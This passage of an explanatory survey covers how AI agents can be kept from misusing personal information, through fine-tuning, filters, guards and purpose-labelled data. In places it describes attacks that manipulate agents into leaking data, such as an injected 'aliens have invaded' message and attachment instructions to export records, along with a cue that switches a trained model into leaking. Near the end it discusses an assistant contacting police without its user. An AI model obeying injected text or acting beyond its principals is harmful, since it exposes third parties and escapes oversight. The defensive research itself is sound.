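Every figure improved, but most of the gain was on scenarios like those used in training. Qwen3-8B's leak rate fell by 33.4 points on those scenarios and by 2.4 points on PrivacyLens. The models also became more useful on the unfamiliar tests. Qwen3-8B's helpfulness on PrivacyLens rose from 1.90 to 2.34 out of 3, and Qwen3-4B included 51.4% of the necessary facts on CIMemories, up from 44.4%. A model that attempts more has more chances to leak, so becoming more useful without leaking more often has some value.

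CI-RL, the method with keyword rewards, seemed to transfer better in the original study. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* reports that leak rates on PrivacyLens, counted only among helpful responses, fell from 52.1% to 29.6% for Mistral-7B and from 38.9% to 29.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Part of each drop came from a prompt that tells the model to reason about each fact before it writes. The prompt alone brought Mistral down to 46.6% and Llama down to 31.5%, so training lowered the rate by another 17 points for Mistral but only about 2 for Llama. The transfer is impressive in one respect, because the training examples were short and involved no tools, while PrivacyLens has long records of tool use.

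*It Takes Two* trained seven models with CI-RL and reported mostly smaller gains on PrivacyLens than the original study. For Qwen2.5-7B, training reduced the leak rate among helpful responses by 6.2 points beyond the effect of the prompt, compared with 11.8 in the original study. The leak rate rose for two models, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B. The comparison isn't exact because the paper promotes a rival method, uses a different judge, and may have trained the models differently.

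The paper's own two-teacher method transferred better, though not evenly. On the test that resembled its training, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's share of answers that revealed nothing restricted rose from 62.5% to 90.7%. On PrivacyLens, its overall leak rate rose slightly, from 25.8% to 26.8%, but its helpfulness score rose from 1.22 to 2.07, and its leak rate among helpful responses fell from 44.8% to 30.4%. Whether this counts as successful transfer depends on which leak rate is used. The rate among helpful responses seems fairer, since the model had become more helpful. After 48 tasks on CIMemories, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had leaked less than 5% of the facts at least once when trained with the two-teacher method, compared with about 21% when trained with CI-RL.

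All these results depend on labels written by models. Tamber and colleagues had to regenerate the labels for CIMemories with GPT-5.5, and some of the new labels are odd. For someone explaining a change in productivity to a performance review committee, GPT-5.5 labelled having had no absences "since becoming sober" as necessary to mention. An agent that sensibly left this out would get a lower completeness score. The lists of sensitive facts in PrivacyLens, which Mistral-7B extracted, also contain mistakes. Some of the apparent failure to transfer may therefore result from flaws in the tests.

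### Did asking first teach the models anything?

Training on the asking-first set mostly seems not to have damaged the models. No model's accuracy rose by more than 1.3 points, though each had between 4 and 36 points left to gain. But the test's yes-or-no questions gave the models no chance to ask anything, so they may have learned to ask without the test showing it.

In a more informative experiment, the researchers trained models to use information freely when a request began with a certain marker word and to ask first when it didn't. The models answered the privacy questions about as well as before when the marker was absent, but much worse when it was present. Evidently, a model can learn both habits and switch between them on a cue.

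For purpose limitation, the cue would be the reason somebody shared the information, perhaps stored with it as "to plan meetings, until the summer". Because that reason varies, it would be much harder to learn than a marker that is always the same. Nobody has tested this, and the experiment supports only the conclusion that a model's use of information can depend on a cue in its input.

Asking first also differs from respecting a purpose because the assistant asks the user, not the colleague who shared the information. Before it drafts the staffing plan, it might ask whether it may check the mailbox for people's availability. The user reasonably says yes, and the colleague's remark about chemotherapy still counts against her. It would be better to ask a more specific question, such as "She told you about Thursdays so that you could move a meeting. Should I take that into account in the staffing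 plan?" The user could still say yes, but would know what they were agreeing to.

### What to test after each fine-tuning

The project page for *Privacy Collapse* recommends adding privacy tests like PrivacyLens to the usual safety checks. A developer should run the same scenarios before and after fine-tuning to see what the training changed. The developer should have the agent write actual messages, and count leaks, omissions and refusals. The agent should have the same instructions and tools as in real use, because the marker experiment shows that a model can pass a test and still leak when some cue is present. If the developer trained the model on PrivacyLens scenarios, as Cheng and colleagues did, the test needs new ones.

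Small changes are easy to miss. Suppose the leak rate rises from 15% to 20% on 200 scenarios. The standard error of the difference, treating the two runs as independent, is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 200) ≈ 0.038

so a rise of 5 points could easily be chance. With 1,000 scenarios, the standard error falls to about 1.7 points and the rise would stand out. Comparing the two versions scenario by scenario makes the test more sensitive still.

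Messages are only part of what can change, so the developer should also rerun a long series of tasks with memory switched on, count how often the agent opens sources it doesn't need, and repeat the staffing plan with and without the colleague's reason in the mailbox. Only the last test would reveal a change in secondary use, and none of the fine-tuning studies included a similar test.

Some developers could avoid the problem by putting examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. *Privacy Collapse* found no significant loss of privacy on either test when the prompt included up to 256 examples of very forward assistance. A few dozen examples may be enough for a company that wants its assistant to sound warmer or to follow the house style for support replies.

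## What can software around the agent enforce?

Software can keep information away from a model, block or rewrite what the model tries to send, and limit what it stores. These limits stay in place when fine-tuning changes the model. But no published system checks that an agent uses a fact only for the reason someone shared it. Most experiments on these systems measure disclosure, though one mainly measures retention and another measures which actions an agent can get approved.

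### Attaching the purpose to the data

Long before there were AI agents, Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues argued in *Hippocratic Databases* (2002) that a database should store the purpose of personal information next to the information itself and run only queries that fit that purpose. In their example, an online bookseller's shipping program can read a customer's name, address, email and list of books, but not the credit card number, and the database keeps the details of a purchase for only a month. A customer can let the bookseller use his orders to recommend books but not to compile lists of what is popular in his region.

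Byun and Li, in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, worked out the check in more detail. They arrange purposes in a tree, with general purposes above specific ones, and label each piece of data with allowed and forbidden purposes. Every query has to state its own purpose, as in "SELECT name FROM customer FOR marketing". The database answers only if that purpose is in the set

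IP* = AIP↓ − PIP↕

where AIP↓ contains the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree, and PIP↕ contains the forbidden purposes and everything above or below them.

Suppose a company stores the colleague's email this way, in a tree where "planning" covers "meetings" and "staffing". If the label allows planning but forbids staffing, the calculation is

{planning, meetings, staffing} − {planning, staffing} = {meetings}

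An assistant that requests the email for the staffing plan doesn't get it. Neither does an assistant that gives the vaguer purpose of planning. It is also sensible to refuse a request whose stated purpose is as vague as "to help you with your work".

This method comes closer to the compatibility test than most newer methods because it compares the new purpose with the original one. Its obvious weakness is that whoever sends the query also states the purpose. Byun and Li therefore check whether the person's job allows that purpose, but many office workers both arrange meetings and plan staffing, so the check would let them state either one.

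The bigger problem is where data goes after someone has read it. Byun and Li leave this out, writing that they are "not concerned with information flow issues". The omission mattered less when the reader was a program that could only print shipping labels, but a language model can restate what it reads in any words and use it for any purpose. If the assistant opens the email to move a meeting and then saves a note that the colleague "has limited availability", the note has no label, and the database can't connect it to the email.

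In information-flow control, as Lahjouji and Colaco explain, each value carries a label, the label spreads to anything that combines that value with others, and a policy restricts where labelled data may go. Of the mechanisms they survey, only this one covers both secrets that emerge from combining harmless facts and secrets that someone can infer across a session.

However, software can't easily tell which of the texts a model has read influenced a given sentence, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. After the assistant has read thirty emails, its summary could be used only for purposes that all thirty labels allow, and there might be no such purpose.

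### Filtering what the agent sees

Software can also remove information before the agent reads it. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) uses two language models. The first sees the user's task and all of the user's data, and selects what is appropriate to reveal for that task. The second deals with the outside party and sees only that selection.

The filter is meant to stop outsiders from tricking an agent by changing the apparent context. In one example, an agent booking a restaurant is told that aliens have invaded and that it must reveal the user's data to save Earth. An ordinary Gemini Ultra agent protected 94% of private data, but only 45% after a single message of this general kind. With the filter, the agent protected 97%, because the model that talked to the attacker had little private data to reveal and the attacker couldn't reach the model that chose the data.

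This evidence is about disclosure under attack, but the design could also prevent misuse that involves no disclosure. If a filter lets through "no Thursdays until the summer" but withholds the reason, which is chemotherapy, the treatment can't influence the staffing plan. The assistant could still keep client visits off the colleague's Thursdays. Hardly any other method in this area can guarantee that a fact had no effect on the result.

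But the promise depends on the filter choosing correctly. Bagdasarian and colleagues' filter considers whether information suits the user's task, and a model could reasonably classify an illness as relevant to next year's staffing. The filter also worked on lists of separate facts, such as a name or a peanut allergy, whereas an email may give the reason and the day in the same sentence.

### Checking and rewriting tool calls

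Zhu and Wang put their check between the agent and its tools. When a user makes a request, their software creates a short-lived certificate that lists the kinds of action the request justifies, the records it covers, the largest effect allowed and an expiry time. The agent then sees only the tools that fit the certificate. If the user asks for a summary, for example, the software hides the export tool.

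The software also checks the contents of each call. If the user asks to delete record 123, the certificate doesn't cover record 124. If the user asks for an entry of 23.50, the software rejects an entry of 2350. Only the user's own message can justify an action, so instructions in an attachment to export everything don't authorize the export. For a longer job, such as finding duplicate records and deleting the one the user approves, the software issues the certificate for deletion only after the user has chosen a record.

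Every call must pass both checks, so an agent can never do more than the organisation's standing policy allows, even if the certificate is badly wrong. But the method can guarantee that the agent stays within the user's request only if the certificate reflects that request accurately and the software doesn't underestimate what each call will do.

The difference appeared in 306 trials with real models. No unsafe action was completed, but in 9% to 27% of the tasks that involved an attack or a mismatched action, the software accepted a draft that the request didn't justify. A person would have had to catch those drafts. Stricter rules eliminated them but substantially reduced usefulness. Still, the results compare well with those of the planner scaffold that Cao and colleagues tried, which reduced one model's drift but also eliminated most of its completed work.

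A certificate would do little about the staffing plan, because it doesn't record why the colleague wrote her email.

Sometimes a tool call is justified but includes more information than the tool needs. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent sends the weather service the hospital's name and full address, although the service needs only the city.

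Li and Xu first measured how common this is, using 20 everyday tasks and three older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B). Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls included personal information that the tool didn't need. With explicit privacy instructions, the share was still 36% for GPT-4o and 76% for Llama. We can't estimate the rate in ordinary use from 20 tasks that all involve personal information, but the problem was clearly not confined to one model.

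Their software intercepts each call and removes unnecessary details, makes them more general, replaces them with placeholders or shortens them. It scores the exposure as

cost = Σ sensitivity × exposure × necessity

where exposure depends on how far the user can trust the service, and the necessity term is 0 for information the tool needs and 1 for everything else. In the weather example, the hospital's name has a sensitivity of 4 and the street address and postcode 3 each. Exposure is 1 for an outside service without a contract, so the cost is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. After the software replaces the location with "New York, NY", the cost is 0.

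Across 307 calls by three models, the basic version reduced this score by 81% to 92%. It typically took under two milliseconds because it uses fixed rules instead of another model. But the score counts only information the software detects, and the basic rules found only about 44% of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers. An optional name-recognition program raised that to 74%.

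Li and Xu report that all the rewritten calls were valid, meaning only that each call still had the required fields. When they ran 20 tasks against mock services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map requests in which the software had removed the address the user wanted to reach.

This could help if the assistant made a calendar entry called "Colleague's chemotherapy", since the software can replace such titles with "Appointment". It is less useful for the letter to the manager, because the basic version treats the whole body of an email as necessary and leaves it unchanged. Catching a mention of the illness there requires an optional step in which a language model judges each detail. The staffing plan contains only names and dates, so there is nothing to rewrite.

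### Reviewing an action before it happens

*Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes a lighter approach with a prompt called PrivacyChecker. The prompt makes the agent list every flow of information its message would involve, using the five parameters of contextual integrity. The agent must then decide whether each flow is appropriate and give a reason before writing the message.

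On the PrivacyLens scenarios, this cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3% and DeepSeek-R1's from 36.1% to 7.3%. Both models became slightly less helpful, with GPT-4o's helpfulness score falling from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3. Models leaked much less when they wrote down their judgments, especially weaker models. Qwen3-14B leaked in 15.9% of cases when it wrote them down and 30.6% when it made them silently. The prompt also works with live tools, but less well in longer tasks. Microsoft reports that it reduced o3's leak rate from 24.3% to 6.7% with two live tools, and from 28.6% to 16.7% with three.

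PrivacyChecker doesn't strictly enforce anything. Wang and colleagues examined the 36 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 leaked information despite using it. In 18, the model had wrongly judged the disclosure acceptable. In 11, it had correctly decided not to share the information but shared it anyway. A separate program that deleted whatever the model had ruled out might have prevented those 11 leaks, but it would have needed to recognise the information however it was worded.

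A separate model can do the reviewing instead. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to do this in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*. A guard model reads a message the agent is about to send and allows or blocks it. A guidance model acts earlier, after the agent reads something new, and advises the agent on what it may share. In their simulations, one person gives an agent shareable and private details, and someone else then asks for all of them.

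The researchers trained both kinds of model on conversations in which an agent had leaked information, cutting each one off just before the leak. They rewarded the guard for correctly blocking or allowing the next message. For the guidance model, they inserted its new advice, let the agent take one more step, and rewarded the advice according to how much the agent shared of what it should share and withheld of what it should withhold. They also had a model improve the agent's ordinary privacy prompt. The first two columns below show results for 100 scenarios not used in training. The last shows results for 15 training scenarios, with attackers who had searched for weaknesses in each defence.

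| Defence | Private details protected | Shareable details shared | Private details protected from tailored attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 80.7% | 8.8% |
| Improved prompt | 85.1% | 82.7% | 55.1% |
| Trained guard | 83.6% | 69.0% | 50.3% |
| Trained guidance | 94.2% | 80.6% | 79.5% |

The guard made the agent less helpful because it rejected messages without explaining why. If a message mixed permitted and private details, the agent often kept resending versions of it, then gave up and shared nothing. The guidance model avoided this by giving the agent instructions, such as to confirm the meeting time and decline to give the home address.

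But only the guard can stop a message, because an agent can ignore advice, and an attacker can sometimes persuade it to. The guard checks only messages to outsiders, though, so it would never check a staffing plan written for the user. The guidance model is better suited to that case because it could flag that the colleague's email was for arranging meetings as soon as the assistant opened it, although nobody has trained one to do this.

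### Reading more than the agent may keep

*Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) describes the most ambitious of these systems. It starts from the observation that an agent may need to read more than it is entitled to keep.

Suppose a user asks, "Do I have a meeting reminder?" The agent opens a notification that contains the sender's name, a time of 3 pm, an office in Building 5 and a phone number. These details help it recognise a reminder, but the user asked only for a yes or a no. Under Purpose IR, the agent keeps only the answer, "yes". An ordinary agent may also copy the details into its plan, summary and memory, where they remain available to later tasks.

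The system turns each request into a small program. A language model with 0.8 billion parameters reads the request, but none of the user's data, and suggests what information the task needs. A conventional program, the compiler, then builds and checks the final version, so the model's suggestion has no authority by itself. The result is a graph

P = (V, E, S)

where V is a set of steps, E the permitted connections between them, and S the release points, the only places where information can leave the program. Each step has a declared type of result, such as a whole number or a single web address. The connections can't form a loop.

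For the request "Send the meeting link and meeting time to my assistant", the graph has four steps.

| Step | What it can read | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Find the meeting link | The user's messages | One web address |
| Find the meeting time | The user's messages | One time |
| Combine them | The link and the time | A short record |
| Send it to the assistant (release point) | The record | A message |

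Only the steps that look for information can read the original messages. Later steps receive only the typed results. If the system finds two conflicting links, it releases neither. It also rejects a link that arrives with surrounding text, because that text could include an access code. It builds the agent's saved state from scratch, using only what passed the release points.

Chen and colleagues prove two properties of this design. Release confinement means that every fact in the saved state came through a release point and traces back only to information the program authorised. Purpose noninterference concerns two different sets of data, O₁ and O₂, that the agent might have read. They count as equivalent for a program P if every information-finding step that feeds a release point gives the same result for both:

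O₁ ≡ₚ O₂ if C(O₁) = C(O₂) for each such step

where C is the step's result. The property is then

O₁ ≡ₚ O₂ ⇒ facts(A(O₁)) = facts(A(O₂))

where A is the saved state. In words, if two sets of data give the same answers to everything the program may ask, the agent must end up keeping the same facts.

For example, one notification might be about a project meeting and another about a meeting with a divorce lawyer. The answer to the user's question is "yes" in both cases, so the saved state must be the same. The proof follows the graph, showing that if the information-finding steps give equal results, so do the steps that depend on them, and so on up to the release points.

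This is very close to what the colleague needs. Suppose the assistant has to find out from her email which days she can't make. It would save "no Thursdays until the summer" whether or not she gave chemotherapy as the reason, so a staffing plan based only on that saved state can't depend on the chemotherapy. This follows from the proof, whereas an experimenter would need hundreds of plans to find evidence of it. The system would first need a defined type for unavailable days, since it accepts only types from a fixed list, such as meeting links and tracking numbers.

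### How well it worked

Chen and colleagues tested Purpose IR on 1,200 cases, split equally between three frameworks for building agents. Their main measure was whether the saved state contained everything the task required and nothing unauthorised, so the results are evidence about retention. For comparison, they adapted Fides, an information-flow control system, and ran it with the same very small model.

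| Method | Nothing unauthorised kept | Task succeeded | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 24.7% | 80.5% | 23.9% |
| Small model filters by task | 96.2% | 26.5% | 25.3% |
| Fides | 99.1% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Purpose IR | 99.6% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

Purpose IR was slightly more private than Fides and much more useful. Most of the privacy came from the release points. When the researchers let the saved state include more than released results, the share of cases with nothing unauthorised fell from 99.6% to 34.9%.

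They also ran it on the 493 PrivacyLens scenarios, which measure disclosure. The agent's action was helpful and free of leaks in 77.3% of them, compared with 66.9% for the next-best method and 61.7% with no protection. The agent still leaked information in 13.4%. The model that wrote the final action saw only what the program released, so either the program released too much or the judge, a small model from 2023, was wrong.

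### What the proofs leave out

The proofs assume that the program is right, but the compiler can check only that it is well formed. All 1,200 programs passed the compiler's checks, yet 200 of the tasks failed. On a separate set of 300 requests that required combining information, the 0.8-billion-parameter model led to correct programs for 194, and a 27-billion-parameter model for 288. On the 30 most complicated requests, the smaller model led to 12 correct programs and the larger one to 22.

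None of the mistakes on those 300 requests exposed private information, so a bad program usually seems to make the agent less useful rather than cause a leak. But the proofs don't guarantee that. If the small model misreads a request for a meeting's time as a request for its subject, the system will release the subject.

The main test also provides little evidence about whether the graph helps. None of its 1,200 cases required combining information, and a flat list of permitted results did equally well. The evidence for the graph therefore comes mostly from the 300 smaller tests.

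Even a correct program can release a revealing value. For example, a video call link that contains the word "oncology" is still a single valid web address. The proofs also cover only the facts in the saved state, not how the agent plans its work or the wider effects of its actions. Choosing who should lead a project would be hard to express in this language, because its steps can find, count, describe and combine information but can't weigh one candidate against another.

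The most important gap for purpose limitation is that Purpose IR takes the purpose from the user's new request. Suppose the user asks for a list of everyone's expected absences, with reasons, to help plan next year's staffing. The compiler could authorise the assistant to find the reasons, and the mention of chemotherapy would pass through a release point. The company would then be using the email for an incompatible purpose, even though every guarantee held. Like Zhu and Wang's certificates, Purpose IR can tie an agent to what the user wants now, but it can't prove that a later use of the data fits the reason the colleague shared it.

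The older databases did store that reason, so combining the two approaches looks promising. A company could label the two facts in the colleague's email separately, as Byun and Li's method allows for fields in a database. "No Thursdays until the summer" might be available for any scheduling, including client visits, while the fact that she is having chemotherapy might be available only for explaining her absence to the user. Purpose IR could then refuse to build a step that reads a fact for a purpose its label forbids, and the labels could follow the released values into memory. The assistant would have what it needs to make the considerate plan without access to the fact about her chemotherapy. Nobody seems to have built this, and someone would have to write the labels.

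### What training can do that software can't

Training and enforcement are good at different things.

| | Software around the agent | Training the model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can hide tools and records for a whole task | Most privacy training scores only the final message |
| Disclosure | Reliable for fixed fields, but needs a model's judgment for free text | Fewer leaks, including some paraphrases |
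| Retention | Can restrict memory to declared results | Hardly tested |
| Use | Can withhold a fact beforehand, but can't control its influence afterwards | Reduced the influence of restricted facts in one model |

The advantage of software over training grows with the number of tasks, because a trained model's small risk of leaking on each task adds up. If software keeps a fact from the model, the model can't leak it on any task unless it can work the fact out from something else. Keeping memories in separate stores for separate activities has the same advantage.

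However, someone has to specify in advance what the software should protect, and lists of forbidden words miss hints and paraphrases, as CI-RL's keywords did. A well-trained model is more likely to detect a hint, and it can write a letter that explains the delay properly without hinting at the protected information. That is why so many of these systems use a language model as the filter, guard or judge. The limit is then only as good as that model's judgment, but a developer can test and retrain the model without changing the agent. Wen and colleagues' guidance model has only 4 billion parameters, and it helped agents running on several different models.

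It isn't clear which approach prevents more leaks, because the reported results are for different models. Microsoft reports that CI-RL training reduced Qwen2.5-14B's leak rate on PrivacyLens from 52.9% to 33.9%, while Wang and colleagues' prompt reduced Qwen3-14B's from 37.5% to 15.9%. There is little reason to choose only one approach.

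## Who decides the purpose, and when may it give way?

The person who shares information usually decides its purpose but seldom states it, so an agent has to infer it. That purpose should give way when someone's life is at risk, and often when the sharer would clearly welcome the new use. Wrongdoing is a harder case, and for now an agent should generally raise it with the user or the company's designated contact rather than report it to outsiders. The main experiment on missing context tests which disclosures models rate as acceptable, and another study measures what users gain from reuse.

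### Working out an unstated purpose

The colleague's email contains several clues to her purpose. She sent it only to the user, whereas a notice to the whole department would suggest that she didn't mind who knew. She was also writing as one co-worker to another. She would tell a doctor the same thing to get treatment, and a close friend perhaps for comfort. The best clue is her request that the user avoid Thursdays until the summer. She mentioned the chemotherapy only to explain that request, so her purpose ends in the summer too.

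An agent could look for the narrowest purpose that explains why she included the fact, then consider whether the new use would surprise her. The compatibility test also depends partly on what people reasonably expect. This approach works less well when a message makes no request. If she had written only that she was having chemotherapy and felt exhausted, she might have wanted only to let the user know. The agent should then assume a narrow purpose, because a mistake would hurt her most.

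The assistant should ask the user when the clues conflict, or when the new use could seriously affect someone and the user is likely to know the answer. Asking every time it moves a meeting would be tiresome. Asking can also leak information. If the assistant found the illness in a shared folder that the user had never opened, asking for permission to mention it would reveal the illness to the user.

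### What happens when context is missing

Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, studied how models fill such gaps. In one example, an insurance agent is about to send a client's insurance information to a coworker in a Slack direct message. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved because it assumed that the company had standard security rules and that coworkers normally share such information, but the dataset's answer was no. Either answer could be right, because the request doesn't specify whether the coworker was handling that client.

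The researchers started with the 493 scenarios by Shao and colleagues and 270 from ConfAIde, all describing improper disclosures. They changed some details of each to create a matching scenario in which sharing was acceptable. Three models then answered yes or no to whether sharing was acceptable. Precision is the share of a model's yes answers that were right, and recall is the share of acceptable disclosures that it approved.

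On the first set, Gemini's precision was 86.5% and its recall 69.0%, so it approved about 340 of the 493 acceptable disclosures and about 53 of the 493 improper ones. Asking a model for more caution made it reject many more acceptable disclosures. When the researchers told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to consider privacy norms, its precision on the ConfAIde scenarios rose from 99% to 100%, but its recall fell from 75.2% to 33.0%.

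Yi and colleagues read the models' explanations and found nine kinds of unstated assumption. The most common was about whether the information was sensitive, which appeared in 79 of 120 explanations for the first set. Assumptions about consent appeared in 23 and about purpose in 16. They then had a model add a detail that settled one of these assumptions, such as that the client had agreed. This raised precision by up to 13.3% and recall by up to 22.3%. Averaged over the nine kinds of detail, Gemini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 77 to 91. Adding details with no bearing on privacy left the score at 77.

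These gains are probably larger than they would be in an office. The researchers gave the model that wrote the added details the right answer and told it to support that answer without giving it away. A real user's reply might be vague, mistaken or self-serving. In this study, "purpose" means the reason for the new disclosure, not the reason someone originally shared the information.

The researchers found that settling an assumption the model had mentioned helped no more than settling a different one. They suspect that the models' explanations don't reflect how they reached their answers. So when an agent says it is unsure about consent, a question about consent may not be the most useful one for it to ask.

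An agent may not ask the user at all. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models answering general questions often recognise ambiguity but rarely ask for clarification. There may also be too much to ask about, since users are unlikely to answer several questions before each email. *ContextLens* (2026) tested models on legal compliance and found that nearly every case had more than five relevant facts that the models couldn't determine.

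### Who has a say?

In the office example, four parties could claim a say in what the assistant does with the colleague's email. The user gives the assistant its tasks. The colleague wrote the email and has the most to lose. The company is legally responsible for the assistant. The model's supplier decides how the model behaves when nobody has given it instructions.

One sensible rule is that any of them may narrow the permitted uses, but only the colleague or the law may widen them. The company could ban health information from staffing plans, and the user could tell the assistant to forget the email. But the user can't make the colleague's remark available for staffing by clicking "allow", because she confided it for another purpose. Between friends, the household exemption removes most of the rule's legal force, but not the moral reason for it.

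Existing products mostly leave the decision to the user. OpenAI's always-on agents, for example, follow Custom Rules that each user sets and go through a separate check before they act.

### Controls that bar reuse by default

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much fuller set of controls, covering whether an agent may be present, what it may collect, what it may do with the data, whether it may stay after a task, and which decisions it may make alone. By default, an agent may not use data for anything beyond the task the user requested. The user must separately allow other uses, such as advertising, drawing inferences about the user, or training models.

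The researchers built eight prototypes to see whether this could work. In one, a user mentions being vegetarian and on a tight budget, then asks about restaurants in a later session. Without controls, the assistant recalls the first conversation and builds a profile. The controls let it discard the conversation when it ends or keep it only for the user to read. In another prototype, an agent booking a trip must ask before taking any type of action the user hasn't already allowed, and it declines to act if it can't reach the user.

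Current products offer much less. Kochar and colleagues examined the documentation for 30 products from 18 companies. Only 7 of the 29 products where the option was applicable let users opt out of analytics or product improvement, and only 6 of 30 let them opt out of human review. The documentation gave the default for just 40% of the settings it described. The researchers also worry that more controls could tire users, as cookie banners do, but leave that question to future studies.

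The default would partly protect the colleague. If the assistant read her email to move a meeting, it couldn't use what it learned about her illness in the staffing plan unless the user allowed it. But if it reopened the mailbox while drafting the plan, it would arguably be using the email for the task the user requested. The colleague has no setting of her own, because the proposal treats other people mainly as recipients of the user's data.

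The prototypes attach the user's preferences to messages between agents and tools, which is a useful mechanism. The colleague's mail program could label her email in the same way, for example with "for planning meetings, until the summer". Somebody would have to make assistants obey such labels, or the user's request would override them.

### The case for combining data

A strict default also prevents some uses of data that would help the user. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* that users gain when their own agent combines data from many services. Amazon knows what someone buys and YouTube knows what they watch, but competition and regulation discourage the two companies from pooling their records. The user can download both sets of records, and also knows things that neither company does, such as whether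 a laptop search was for work or for a present.

In one experiment, 15 people gave data from services such as Amazon, Google and Twitter to an agent running on their own computer. The agent recommended some YouTube videos like those the person already watched and others meant to uncover new interests. People wanted to watch 45.3% of the videos meant to uncover new interests when the agent had only YouTube data, and 58.3% when it also had data from the other services. Predictions of what people would buy on Amazon improved less. The actual purchase was among the agent's top five guesses in 90.0% of tests, up from 86.6%.

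The study is small, but it is evidence that secondary use can benefit people. It doesn't really contradict Kochar and colleagues, since a user could turn on this kind of reuse. The two differ more on what a sensible default would be.

Neither proposal properly deals with people who never agreed. Wang and colleagues discuss the danger that one AI company will hold the data from a user's whole digital life, and answer that models will increasingly run on people's own devices. That would do little for the colleague, because the staffing plan harms her wherever the model runs. One of their examples is that a user's sudden interest in cooking might come from a partner's birthday, which is information about the partner. The GDPR gives people a right to take their data from one service to another, provided this does not harm the rights and freedoms of others.

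The experiment mostly used searches, purchases and viewing histories, which record what the users themselves did. It is therefore a good argument for letting an agent combine a user's shopping and viewing data, but a weak one for letting it use what other people have told that user in confidence.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The Model Spec, which OpenAI revised on 29 October 2026, describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't cover. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section on memories, files and tool results, under which a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available" and should weigh the benefit against risks such as stale information or the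 wrong audience. The model should ask or state its assumption when something is unclear or sensitive, or where a mistake would be serious. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed.

The Spec also refers to contextual integrity. If a user once told the model that she was pregnant, the model mustn't reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. The example is sound but easy, since the model only has to leave something out and the user can read the draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show models what to do in difficult cases.

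The colleague's position is less clear. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the five values is care, which includes attention to the circumstances of "those affected". A model could reasonably apply that to her. According to Mowshowitz, the rules that users and developers can't override now put more emphasis on preventing models from exposing private information or breaking the law. The staffing plan exposes no private information, but it probably breaks the law, so a model that recognized this would have grounds to refuse.

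But the colleague can't give the model orders. In an edition from October of the previous year, OpenAI (2025) ranked its own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users' instructions, while text from tools had no authority unless someone higher up granted it. Mowshowitz finds this ranking essentially unchanged. Even if the colleague had written "please use this only for meetings", the model would not have to obey. This makes sense for security, because otherwise an attacker could control an assistant by sending it an email. The model can still take the colleague's sentence as evidence of what she wanted.

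In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic relies more on character and judgment than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz thinks this difference has since grown. The constitution lists privacy among many values for Claude to weigh, without giving it a fixed rank. Like OpenAI, Anthropic wants its model to treat instructions inside an email as information, not as commands. It also wants Claude to be considerate towards people it isn't working for, but not to represent their interests.

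So both companies leave the staffing plan largely to the model's judgment. They give clearer guidance about revealing a fact than about quietly relying on it, and neither explains how a model should weigh an absent colleague's purpose against a user's legitimate request. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### A threat to someone's life

Suppose the colleague collapses in a meeting and the user asks the assistant what to do. The ambulance crew needs to know about the chemotherapy, because it can make an ordinary infection deadly. Although she mentioned it only to plan meetings, the assistant should tell the user to call an ambulance and mention the treatment. Asking for permission first would waste time, and the user already knows about the illness.

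The law allows a co-worker to tell the crew about the chemotherapy. The GDPR permits the use of personal data to protect someone's vital interests, and this includes health data if the person is physically unable to consent.

A threat from another person is a harder case. While looking for a free date, the assistant might open an unread email in which a former employee threatens to shoot a named manager that evening. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* includes separate rules from an earlier edition of the Spec on protecting privacy and on preventing imminent harm, which seem to conflict here. But the sender's privacy deserves little weight. The better argument for silence is that the assistant might have misread a joke or a line from a play.

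That is really an argument for telling the user at once. The email was addressed to the user, who may know the sender and can judge whether he is serious. But if the user doesn't answer, Kochar and colleagues' proposed default of declining an action when the user is away could be fatal.

There is a strong case for letting the assistant call the police itself when the threat is specific and only hours remain. But a mistake could send armed officers to an innocent person's home, and many people wouldn't want software that might report anything in their mail. A company could avoid much of this problem by naming a security officer whom the assistant may alert at any hour. If there is no such contact and the assistant can't reach the user, calling the emergency services seems easier to defend than staying silent.

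People in a similar position have wide permission to act and sometimes must. The GDPR's recitals treat reporting a possible crime to the authorities as a legitimate interest, unless a duty of secrecy forbids it. American health privacy rules let a doctor disclose information in good faith to prevent a serious and imminent threat. German criminal law punishes anyone who has credible information about a planned murder in time to prevent it but warns neither the authorities nor the intended victim. In England, an ordinary bystander generally has no such duty but may call the police.

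### Evidence of serious wrongdoing

Now suppose the user asks why a supplier is late, and the assistant finds emails suggesting that a manager arranged to forge safety tests. The case for silence is stronger here than with the shooting threat. The assistant has seen only part of the correspondence, and there may be an innocent explanation. People would also write less candidly if they thought software was searching their mail for misconduct.

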